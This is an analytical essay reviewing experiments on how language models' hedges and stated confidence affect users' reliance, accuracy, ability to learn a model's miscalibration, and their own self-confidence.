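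Of the 186 participants who had seen the hedges, 102 thought that the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought that it was trying to avoid liability or seem human. Someone who takes a hedge for legal caution has little reason to doubt that answer more than any other.

### What a hedge costs

A hedge may lead users to reject a right answer as well as a wrong one. Kim and colleagues' exploratory figures can be used to estimate roughly when the harm outweighs the benefit. With a first-person hedge, the share of questions users got right rose from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and fell from 92% to 89% when it was right. With an impersonal hedge, it rose from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and fell from 95% to 83% when it was right.

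Suppose that an answer has a chance *w* of being wrong, that hedging increases users' accuracy by *g* if the answer is wrong, and that it reduces their accuracy by *l* if the answer is right. A hedge then makes users more accurate on average if

$$w\,g > (1-w)\,l, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

For the first-person hedge, *g* is 8.4 points and *l* is 3.0 points, so hedging helps if the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 44%. If a model is right 90% of the time, adding "I'm not sure" to every answer would make its users less accurate, but adding it only to the answers most likely to be wrong could make users more accurate. These thresholds are approximate because they come from just eight questions.

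When models do hedge, they may often do so in the right places. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the error rate for hedged answers was above both thresholds. But the rate for unhedged answers was also above the lower one, so the models should probably have used first-person hedges more often on questions that hard.

The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the man with the painkiller rejects a correct answer, he has a sore back for an extra day, but if he accepts a wrong one, he may end up in hospital. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the threshold for the first-person hedge falls from 26% to about 3%. Nearly every answer about drug interactions might then need a hedge, but if every answer had one, the hedges would not help him tell which answers to check.

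The cost of hedging was much higher in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment. In an earlier pilot, people working alone got only about 26% of the puzzles right. Combining this figure with the switching rates above gives a threshold of nearly 90%, so low confidence would help only if the advice was almost certainly wrong. People who are usually wrong on their own lose a lot by rejecting right advice, and they seldom have a right answer to protect from wrong advice. (The estimate is crude, because it assumes that the pilot figure holds for every group of puzzles.)

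Exaggerated confidence could even help such people. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that making an AI system seem more confident than it was could improve users' accuracy. That can happen when people give good advice too little weight. In the logic puzzles, participants rejected about a third of right corrections even when the AI was highly confident. But exaggeration would also lead users to accept more wrong answers, so it helps only while the system is much better than they are, and it takes away their means of telling when the system isn't.

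### Uncertainty about words, steps and whole answers

A single hedge at the start of a long answer does not show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. All participants saw the same answers, but each of the four groups saw the uncertainty in a different form:

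- **No uncertainty:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar with one uncertainty score.
- **Relations:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **Single words:** the answer with less certain words highlighted in red.

None of the displays made people more accurate. Accuracy was 66% without uncertainty information, 65% with either highlighted words or the diagram, and 62% with the bar, and the differences were not significant. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% against 67%), both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The bar and the diagram hardly changed agreement, though they made people less sure of their own final answers.

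The highlighting may have had its effect because it showed word probabilities, which can be high throughout a false sentence. A reader who sees little red in such a sentence may take it to be true. The model's overall scores had a different problem, because current methods are often overconfident even about wrong answers. The researchers wanted the displays to reflect those methods, so they did not select answers with good scores.

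The diagram reduced checking. People who had it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those with no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people will treat the model's own account of its uncertainty as a substitute for an independent source. But people with the diagram searched the web more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions, about the same as the overall rate for people without it) than when it was right (16%). The diagram may therefore have helped people avoid some unnecessary searches, though they did not answer more questions correctly.

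These results limit what one can infer from Kim and colleagues' experiment, which used similar questions and measures. A numerical uncertainty score for the whole answer is roughly equivalent to a verbal hedge, yet in the later study it did not significantly reduce agreement. But that study had only 48 people in each group, so it could have missed an effect of a few points. Its displays, which included a bar, an interactive diagram and coloured text, also differed in appearance as well as level of detail, and all of them are easier to overlook than a plain "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer.

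### Differences between languages

How much doubt a hedge conveys depends partly on how often speakers of the language hedge. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama models nearly 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer, then classified the expressions as weak, moderate or strong.

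The models roughly followed the norms of each language. In Japanese, whose speakers hedge a lot, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak. In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% or 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. About 14% of its Mandarin answers were therefore both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5% in English.

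Some of the difference in errors arises because the models knew or understood less in the other languages. GPT-4o got 81% of the questions right in English and between 76% and 78% in the rest. Its strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers as a whole, so the strong wording carried some information about accuracy. In German, however, the smallest Llama model got 77% of all its answers wrong and the same share of its strongly worded ones.

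The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak expressions in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the participant chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

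The same participants relied more on all three kinds of expression, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. If speakers of a language hedge routinely, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt, so listeners have some reason to discount it. Developers therefore can't protect Japanese users just by making a model hedge more, or by translating the hedges that worked in English.

Rathi and colleagues calculate an "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often users rely on strongly worded answers by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The two rates come from different tasks, because the models answered exam questions while the users were given geography questions. Multiplying them also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, as they must when they can't see the answer. Users who saw whole answers might reject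 some of the wrong ones as implausible, so the figure is better for comparing languages than for predicting how often people will be misled.

### How the effect depends on the task

The effect of wording ranges from very large to undetectable, depending on what other information people have. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an early study with a simulated trivia task, reports how often people relied on an AI's reply after each of many opening phrases. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, so each probably represents about 25 judgments. The table compares these results with those of experiments in which people saw a whole answer or had tried the question themselves.

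| Study | What people had to go on | Accepted with confident or plain wording | Accepted with doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | A trivia question and an opening phrase | 96% ("I am certain it's") | 4% ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") |
| Fregosi and colleagues, right advice | A logic puzzle they had got wrong alone | about 65% | about 14% |
| Fregosi and colleagues, wrong advice | A logic puzzle they had got right alone | about 32% | about 12% |
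| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedge | A whole medical answer, links and web search | 80% | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedge | The same | 85% | 71% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, bar for the whole answer | A whole medical answer, links and web search | 67% | 66% |

The 92-point difference in the first row shows that people understand what the phrases mean. It doesn't show that people would give the phrases that much weight in ordinary use, because participants had almost nothing else to go on. The medical experiments are closer to what chatbot users do, and the difference in those was between 1 and 14 points. Participants could read the explanation and look things up, so the hedge was only one of several things to consider. The kind of display also varied, so the table can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the task.

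The table groups plain wording with confident wording because people treat the two alike. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on replies with no expression of certainty than on replies that claim to be sure. Models seldom hedge unless asked, so most of the overconfidence users encounter is probably in plainly worded replies, and removing words such as "certainly" would do little to reduce it.

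The effect of hedging also depends on what people can do after rejecting an answer. Kim and colleagues' experiment used yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues used four-option questions, and hedging improved people's estimates of the model's accuracy but not their own answers. Most questions to chatbots have more than two possible answers, so a hedge is likely to help only if the user knows something about the subject, can check the answer, or can put off the decision.

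Even where hedges helped, they undid only part of the harm from seeing a wrong answer. On the questions the AI got wrong, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment were right 65% of the time without AI and 33% of the time after reading its unhedged answers. Hedged answers raised the figure to 48% or 52%. Many people evidently still believed a fluent wrong answer despite the hedge before it.

Most of the models in these experiments are old, but that matters less here than in tests of accuracy, because the experiments measured how people respond to wording. A more serious limitation is that participants answered questions someone else had chosen and had little to lose by being wrong. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine might take "I'm not sure" more seriously than they did, or might want relief badly enough to ignore it.

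## Whether users learn to correct for a miscalibrated model

A person who uses the same chatbot every day might learn to discount its confidence, as people do with a friend who is always sure. Stanciu and Fiser's participants did not make this correction for human advisers, even though they saw the right answer every time. People did better in a later experiment with a single AI adviser, where the correction was much easier than it is for chatbot users.

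### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people online for a task that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct, received immediate feedback, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

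The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. The table gives its typical confidence before rounding and the share of trials that participants judged correctly.

| AI's confidence | When right | When wrong | Participants, trials 1–10 | Participants, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
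| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Every group improved. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. By then they also accepted 92% of its right answers. People with the reversed AI began below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that an answer was right. In that group, 44% failed to learn the pattern, judging at most 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

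Even when the AI was overconfident, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Participants only had to raise their threshold for accepting an answer from 50% confidence to about 73%.

### How people adjust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into her own estimate, *v*, of the chance that the AI is right:

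$$\text{logit}(v) = b + w\cdot\text{logit}(c), \qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit is the log-odds. The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, which alone determines her estimate when the AI states 50%. The number *w* is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, her estimate equals the AI's stated confidence. If *w* is 0, she ignores the AI's confidence, and if *w* is negative, her estimate falls as the AI's confidence rises.

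On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose a participant with these values sees the overconfident AI state a confidence of about 73%, a level at which it is right half the time. The logit of 73% is 1, so the logit of her estimate is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1 = 1.29, which makes *v* about 78%. This is slightly higher than the AI's stated confidence and far higher than its actual accuracy of 50%.

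She then learns whether the AI was right (*g* = 1) or wrong (*g* = 0), and adjusts both numbers in proportion to her error:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\text{logit}(c)$$

The learning rates, α, differ for right and wrong answers. In the overconfident group, the average rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. If the AI is wrong in this case, *b* falls to 0.24 and *w* to 0.65, and the next time the AI states 73%, the user puts its chance of being right at about 71%. After a right answer, the average rates were 0.29 for *b* and 0.55 for *w*, so her estimate would rise to about 81%. People in this group therefore reacted to errors mainly by trusting the AI less overall, and to successes mainly by paying more attention to its confidence.

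By the last trial, the group's average *b* was −1.9 and its average *w* was about 2.8. A person with these values would estimate a 13% chance that the AI is right when its stated confidence is 50%, down from 65% at the start. That is a large improvement, because the overconfident AI is nearly always wrong at that level. When its stated confidence is 88%, her estimate rises from 88% to 98%. At 73%, however, her estimate would still be about 71%. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that people learned to tell good answers from bad ones without fully correcting for the cases in between.

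The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' judgments, so it describes the learning fairly well, even if people don't actually do this kind of arithmetic. In the model, participants who never learned the reversed signal started with positive sensitivity, like everyone else, and ended with an average *w* of 0.01, while successful learners reached −2.15. The AI's confidence no longer misled the unsuccessful group because they had stopped following it, but they had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

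### Recovering from confident mistakes

People seemed to learn less well in an earlier experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*. An AI called Marvin answered 50 hard questions about capital cities and got half of them wrong. It expressed its confidence in words, such as "I'm sure" or "I'm not certain, but maybe". For each answer, participants chose whether to rely on it or look it up later, and then got feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up.

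One group of 25 people played with a calibrated Marvin, which was always right when it sounded confident and always wrong when it hedged. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of its confident answers and 7% of its hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and nearly 1%. They made the right choice 97% of the time over the whole game.

Another 25 people had an overconfident Marvin, which gave five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds. They made the right choice in 76% of those rounds. For the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was as reliable as in the calibrated version, but they still made the right choice only 86% of the time. They then also relied on 9% of its hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the comparison group. A third group had an underconfident Marvin that hedged five right answers early on. They recovered fully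 and made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds.

The researchers are too harsh in calling the second group overreliant in the first 20 rounds for relying on 81% of confident answers when only 66% were right. The figures imply that Marvin gave about 15 confident answers in those rounds, five of them wrong, and nothing in the wording showed which five. Under this scoring, an answer that is 66% likely to be right is worth relying on. A person who relied on every confident answer and no hedged one would have chosen correctly in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%, about what participants achieved. Their difficulty came later, when Marvin's wording had become reliable and they didn't go back to following it.

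### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that numbers are easier to correct than words. A person can decide to accept answers at 80% but not at 70%, whereas it is hard to draw a line between "I'm sure" and "I'm certain". But people have also had trouble recovering from confident mistakes when the AI gave numbers.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 made-up questions with an AI's answers and its confidence as a percentage. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and then saw the result. For one group, the AI made five confident mistakes in a row after the tenth question, and then its confidence became informative again. Over the remaining 45 questions, this group earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who had not seen the mistakes.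 Another group saw five right answers with low confidence instead. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident mistakes, but their earnings also fell, to 4.2 cents per question.

The stability of the source is a better explanation. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the AI's confidence followed one pattern throughout, so all 50 answers gave participants evidence of that pattern. In the other two experiments, the AI changed and nobody told participants that it had. Some lasting caution was reasonable, since an AI that has been confidently wrong five times may be so again, but participants lost points or money by being cautious.

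Learning also depends on how much the model's expressed confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI usually gave a lower confidence figure when it was wrong, so people could learn to reject those answers. Marvin sounded just as sure in its five confident errors as in its right answers, so practice would not have helped people tell them apart.

Feedback came immediately in all three experiments, so its speed can't explain the difference. Incentives might explain part of it, because Li and Steyvers paid participants for correct judgments, while Marvin's points did not affect pay. The rise in reliance on hedges from 3% to 9% is weak evidence, because the Marvin groups were small and the researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

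### What chatbot users would need

Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly because they had a signal that separated right answers from wrong ones, only one kind of task, a source that stayed the same, and quick feedback on every answer. Chatbot users seldom have all of these.

The confidence of real language models separates right answers from wrong ones much less well than the AI's confidence did in Li and Steyvers' experiment, where the AUROC was above 0.99. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviews published AUROC values and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. If the confidence of the AI in the experiment had been that weak a signal, but otherwise followed the same kind of distribution, even a perfect learner could have correctly judged whether an answer was right only about 64% to 77% of the time. *The Metacognitive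 Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers from 33 models, shows that models' stated confidence is often bunched near the top of the scale. A user who mostly sees figures between 90% and 100% has little variation to learn from.

Chatbots also answer many kinds of questions, and a correction learned on one kind may not work on another. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested a model that predicts events. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A user could learn to lower both figures. But the AUROC of the model's stated confidence (0.5 is chance) was about 0.76 on that set of questions and 0.59 on another, so its confidence would be nearly useless to the same user on the second set. Even within one subject, the usefulness of a model's stated confidence can depend on when the model gives it. In *Beyond Calibration*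 (2026), the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics problems was 0.50 when it stated its confidence before solving them and 0.79 when it did so afterwards.

People adjust their trust in an AI by subject, but only partly. In another of Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiments, the AI made confident mistakes in only one of two subjects, mathematics or trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the mistakes and by 0.53 cents on the other. As with an invented reference, doubting the AI on the other subject is sensible only if its faults in the two subjects are correlated.

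Companies also replace their models, often before a user could have learned much about them. *ConfidenceBench* found that newer models are not always better calibrated, so a user can't assume that a new model needs less correction than the old one. An outdated correction can do harm. Suppose someone has learned the average correction for Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI, then switches to the standard one without knowing it. If she accepts only answers she thinks are more likely right than wrong, she will reject about a quarter of the standard AI's right answers.

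The greatest obstacle is probably a lack of feedback. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few interactions. The paper points out that such feedback may be rare in real life. It can arrive late, as with advice on diet or money, or never, as with many historical and political questions. A user who asks ten medical questions a month and learns the truth about one of them would need more than four years to get as much feedback as Li and Steyvers' participants got in nine minutes.

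Without feedback, few people notice that an AI is overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of those whose AI averaged 80% confidence recognised that it was overconfident. They had little basis for judging the AI except whether it agreed with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that people also judge human advisers by agreement when they get no feedback.

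In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants that the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during the practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. This was probably due mostly to the warning, because ten practice answers are too few to reveal a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy. A gap that size would be twice the standard error only after more than 80 checked answers. On the 30 photographs that followed, participants took the AI's advice less often than people in the first experiment (46% against 70%). They accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. The AI improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points in the first experiment. Participants needed to lower the AI's confidence figures by 10 points, but many seem to have concluded instead that its answers were bad.

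Partial feedback can make a user's trust in a chatbot less accurate than no feedback would. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and its user discovers one in five of its errors and counts every other answer as right. The chatbot will appear to be right 94% of the time (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80). If she learns as Li and Steyvers' model describes, her estimate of its accuracy will move towards 94%, and after long experience she will trust it even more than its stated confidence suggests she should.

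Users could discover more errors by checking, but many don't. In a consumer survey by F-Secure (2026), 30% said they regularly check chatbots' answers, 35% said they sometimes do, and the rest said they rarely or never do. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are self-reported and F-Secure sells security products. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined users' behaviour in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation. They may have checked elsewhere, for instance by running the program, which Anthropic could not see.

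Programming is one of the few uses that come close to the conditions of Li and Steyvers' experiment. A programmer may use one model for similar tasks all day, and a program that crashes gives immediate feedback. She could well learn when to rely on the model's confidence, at least for errors that show up when the program runs. But this would do little to help her judge the same model's answers about medicines.

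Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct an AI's confidence, designers may be able to release less well-calibrated systems without making users' decisions worse. That may be reasonable for a specialised tool whose users soon learn whether each answer was right, but users of a general chatbot lack the feedback they would need to make the correction. A developer could instead estimate *b* and *w* for each subject from its own tests, show users the corrected confidence, and repeat the process whenever it changes the model.

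## Whether users come to feel as sure as the model

A model's stated confidence may change how sure users are of themselves, as well as how far they trust the model. Suppose a trainee pharmacist decides whether two drugs are safe together, notes how sure she is, and only then looks at a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot's answer is that the drugs are safe, with a stated confidence of 90%, and she adopts it, she may end up about 90% sure of that answer.

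A user's self-confidence is how sure she is of her own judgment. After a week of seeing the chatbot state 90%, she may rate the first judgments she makes, before seeing its answer, at 85%, up from 70%. If she still does this a month later, on a ward with no chatbot, the effect has lasted after she stopped using it.

People can reasonably be surer of an answer because a good source gave the same one, but it is much harder to justify being surer of their own unaided judgments because a chatbot expresses confidence in its answers. When a person's self-confidence moves towards a partner's level, psychologists call it confidence alignment, or confidence matching. They first studied it in pairs of people.

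### Confidence in pairs of people

In one type of experiment, two people sit in the same room and judge the same images on separate screens. If their answers differ, they talk until they agree on one. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) analysed transcripts of these conversations from 16 pairs and found 35 types of expression for confidence, such as "I think I saw something". *Instituting interaction* reports that the pairs who did well settled on a stable set of shared terms, which let them compare how sure each person was.

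Two people can share a vocabulary without being equally sure. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* gives an example: if one person begins with "I did not see anything", the partner will most likely reply with a phrase containing "see". That phrase could be "I saw it clearly", which expresses the opposite degree of confidence. Numerical ratings test more directly whether people's levels of confidence converge.

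Dan Bang and colleagues used such ratings in 2017. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues describe the procedure in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026). Each participant answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw their partner's answer and rating. A computer took the more confident of the two answers as the pair's joint answer. Partners' ratings were more alike than those of people who worked in isolation.

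Under that rule, partners have a good reason to match each other's range of confidence ratings. If one partner's ratings never fall below 85% and the other's never rise above 80%, the first partner decides every question, including those on which she is nearly guessing. Once both use the same range, whoever is surer by their own standards decides each question. Bang and colleagues found that matching made joint answers most accurate when the partners were about equally able, and that it helped less when they were not.

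*Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2022) removed this reason for matching confidence, because participants did not talk or make joint decisions. They made perceptual judgments alone, then while seeing a partner's answers and confidence ratings, then alone again. Blanchard and colleagues report that the partners' ratings still converged almost immediately.

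Researchers have offered two main explanations. People may automatically imitate a partner's level of confidence, much as they pick up an accent, or they may deliberately adjust their ratings to gain or share influence. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had no joint answer to influence, so their result favours imitation over that kind of adjustment. But a partner's confidence is also information about the task, and participants may have been learning from it.

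### An AI that was 80% sure

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar three-part design with an AI as the partner. The 270 participants, recruited online in the United States, saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 alongside the AI, and 40 alone again. For each question they moved a slider to one side or the other, and its distance from the middle gave their self-confidence, from 51% to 100%.

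The AI was a conventional statistical classifier, not a language model. In the middle stage it answered 32 of the 40 questions correctly (80%) and stated 80.4% confidence on average, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. Participants working without it were right about 64% of the time.

Participants always gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so a change in these ratings could not come from adopting the AI's answer to the same question. For a third of the participants, the AI was an adviser, and they made the final decision after seeing its prediction. For another third it was a peer, and the computer selected the more confident answer. The rest watched the AI decide. Half of the participants in each role learned after every question whether they had been right.

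Li and colleagues averaged each participant's confidence in each stage and measured its distance from 80.4%. Compared with the first stage, the distance was 0.42 standard deviations smaller while participants worked with the AI and 0.30 smaller afterwards. These changes are small. In the adviser groups, the standard deviation of the distance was about 5 points during the middle stage. If that is typical, participants' confidence moved about 2 points closer to the AI's and stayed about 1.5 points closer afterwards.

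Feedback weakened the effect. Without feedback, participants' confidence moved 0.53 standard deviations closer to the AI's and was still 0.41 closer in the last stage. With feedback, it moved 0.32 closer, and the 0.18 that remained in the last stage was not statistically significant. The evidence that alignment lasts therefore comes mainly from people who didn't know how well they were doing, as is often the case for users of a general chatbot.

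The AI's role made no significant difference, so participants may have aligned even when they only watched it.

In the adviser groups, participants' confidence in their final decisions was on average 3.0 points from the AI's mean confidence, compared with 7.9 points for their first decisions. Most of this extra closeness was justified, because their final answers matched the AI's 88% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time, which gave them good reason to be roughly 80% sure. They had no such reason to become surer of their first answers, which were no more accurate than before.

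### An accurate figure that misleads people about themselves

In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less sure than the AI. Suppose one of them is right 64% of the time and is 72% sure on average. If her confidence rises to 76%, it exceeds her accuracy by 12 percentage points instead of 8. Better calibration of the AI would not prevent this, because its 80% confidence was already an accurate estimate of its own reliability and was too high only as an estimate of hers.

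Matching the AI's confidence more closely would help some of the other participants. Twenty-five were overconfident and surer than the AI, so lowering their confidence towards the AI's would bring it closer to their accuracy. Another 44 were underconfident and less sure than the AI, so raising their confidence would help until it exceeded their accuracy.

Among the 201 people, Li and colleagues found that those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors, with a correlation of −0.80 between this distance and the error after controlling for accuracy. This follows almost from arithmetic alone, because if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the surer one is more overconfident. The correlation also compares different people, so it can't show that the AI changed anyone's confidence.

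Li and colleagues also report that more accurate participants were slightly surer of themselves in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but not in the second (0.06) or third (0.03). They take this as a sign of worse calibration overall. But in a sample of 270, a drop from 0.17 to 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how alignment could harm joint decisions. Suppose a person who is right 64% of the time works with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 51% of questions. On another 29% only the AI is right, and on 13% only the person is. If the AI's answer wins every disagreement, the pair is right 80% of the time. If the two state equal confidence and a coin toss settles each disagreement, the pair is right only 72% of the time:

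$$0.512 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.288 + 0.128) = 0.72$$

This is an extreme case, since the shifts in the experiment were small and confidence still varied from question to question. But it shows why matching confidence suits partners of equal ability, who would lose no accuracy by choosing between their answers with a coin toss.

When the AI was an adviser, participants with larger calibration errors rejected more of its correct advice (correlation 0.34) and accepted less of its wrong advice (−0.23). Their final decisions were somewhat less accurate (−0.22). If these correlations reflect cause and effect, people who become as sure as an AI may rely on it too little. The trainee pharmacist might keep her own wrong answer because the chatbot's confidence had made her more sure of herself.

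Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident users an AI that expresses less confidence. This might lower the users' self-confidence, but it would also misinform them about the AI's answers. Fregosi and colleagues found that people reject a lot of correct advice when the AI sounds unsure. Li and colleagues also recommend telling users how often they themselves are right, which avoids that problem.

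### Whether participants imitated the AI

Li and colleagues conclude that imitation is a key reason for the alignment. Their experiment can't establish this, or even that the AI caused the change, because every participant worked with an AI and the AI's average confidence was always the same.

People may simply grow surer as a task becomes familiar. Most participants were less sure than the AI, so any general rise in confidence would look like alignment with it. For example, if practice alone raised a participant's confidence from 70% to 73%, her distance from the AI's average of 80.4% would fall from 10.4 points to 7.4. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possible confound.

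They give two reasons for thinking that the AI was responsible. One is that participants' accuracy did not change between stages, which suggests that they were not learning the task. But people can become more comfortable with a task without getting better at it. Blanchard and colleagues cite several studies in which working with a partner made people more confident but no more accurate.

The other reason is that some participants who began surer than the AI became less sure, so confidence did not simply rise for everyone. Some of these falls would have happened anyway through regression to the mean. A person's average confidence over 40 questions depends partly on chance, so people with unusually high averages will tend to have somewhat lower ones on the next 40.

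The timing is better evidence for an effect of the AI, because the distance fell in the middle stage, when the AI appeared. But that stage also used new questions. The researchers selected these by hand and did not control their difficulty within each stage. A group that answered the same 120 questions without AI would have shown how much of the change to expect from practice and the questions themselves.

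Suppose the AI did cause the alignment. Participants could still have moved towards its confidence without imitating it.

Anchoring might explain why participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, and participants saw 40 percentages averaging about 80, each shortly before they set the slider for their next answer. To test for anchoring, researchers could show the same numbers with a different meaning, such as the percentage of people in a survey who own a car. If self-confidence still moved towards 80%, the cause would be the numbers rather than the AI's confidence.

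Participants may also have been learning how hard the task was. Few people know how well one can predict income from eight facts. If an AI is usually about 80% sure, that is some evidence that the facts are quite informative, so a participant could reasonably think that her own predictions were better than she had supposed. Her mistake would be to overlook that the AI used the same facts better than she did. This explanation fits the effect of feedback, because someone who knows her own score has less need to infer it from the AI's confidence. But feedback would also restrain imitation, or a rise in confidence that came from practice, so its effect fits those explanations too.

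Participants may also have been learning how to use the slider. *Does interaction matter?* describes the "mapping problem" of turning a sense of certainty into a point on a scale. A participant who feels fairly sure may not know whether to call that 70% or 80%. If the AI states 80% for cases that she finds fairly clear, she may start to do the same without feeling any surer. Participants had no financial reason to resist this, because Li and colleagues paid bonuses only for getting more than 90% of a stage right, not for accurate confidence ratings.

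The result is less likely to come from participants deliberately adjusting their ratings for influence. They had a motive to raise their ratings only when the AI was a peer and the more confident answer won, yet alignment did not differ significantly between roles. This limited motive may also explain why feedback weakened alignment here but strengthened it in Bang and colleagues' experiment, where the more confident answer won in every pair. Feedback gives people who share a decision a reason to adjust their ratings, because it shows them whose answers deserve more weight, while it mostly shows other people how often they are right themselves.

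### Felt and reported confidence

The best evidence on these explanations comes from two experiments in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, 2024), with 29 and 59 participants. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots or, in some sessions of the second experiment, which of two displays was redder. Each worked with two partners in turn, whose confidence averaged about 67% and about 92%. Participants thought the partners were earlier participants of similar ability, but a computer generated each partner's answers, which were right about 80% of the time. Li and colleagues' design lacked this comparison.

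In one session, participants got no feedback, and the researchers paid them for both correct answers and accurate confidence ratings. They were 4.5 points surer with the confident partner than with the hesitant one in the first experiment, and 5.7 points surer in the second. In another session, where they got feedback and the more confident answer became the joint answer, the differences were 7.4 and 7.5 points. These differences were 18% to 30% of the 25-point difference between the partners.

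To find out whether participants also felt surer, Friedemann and colleagues hid the partner's answer on a third of the trials and let participants look at an easier version of the display before making a final choice. A person who declines this help is presumably surer of her first answer. Participants asked for help more often when they were wrong (about 45% of the time) than when they were right (about 36%), so the measure has some validity.

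In the session without feedback, participants tended to decline help more often with the confident partner, which suggests that they really felt surer. The evidence is weak, since the difference fell short of statistical significance in both experiments (p = 0.09 and 0.10). In the session with joint decisions, participants reported higher confidence with the confident partner but did not ask for help less often. At the same stated confidence, they declined help more often with the hesitant partner, so they seem to have understated their confidence to match his.

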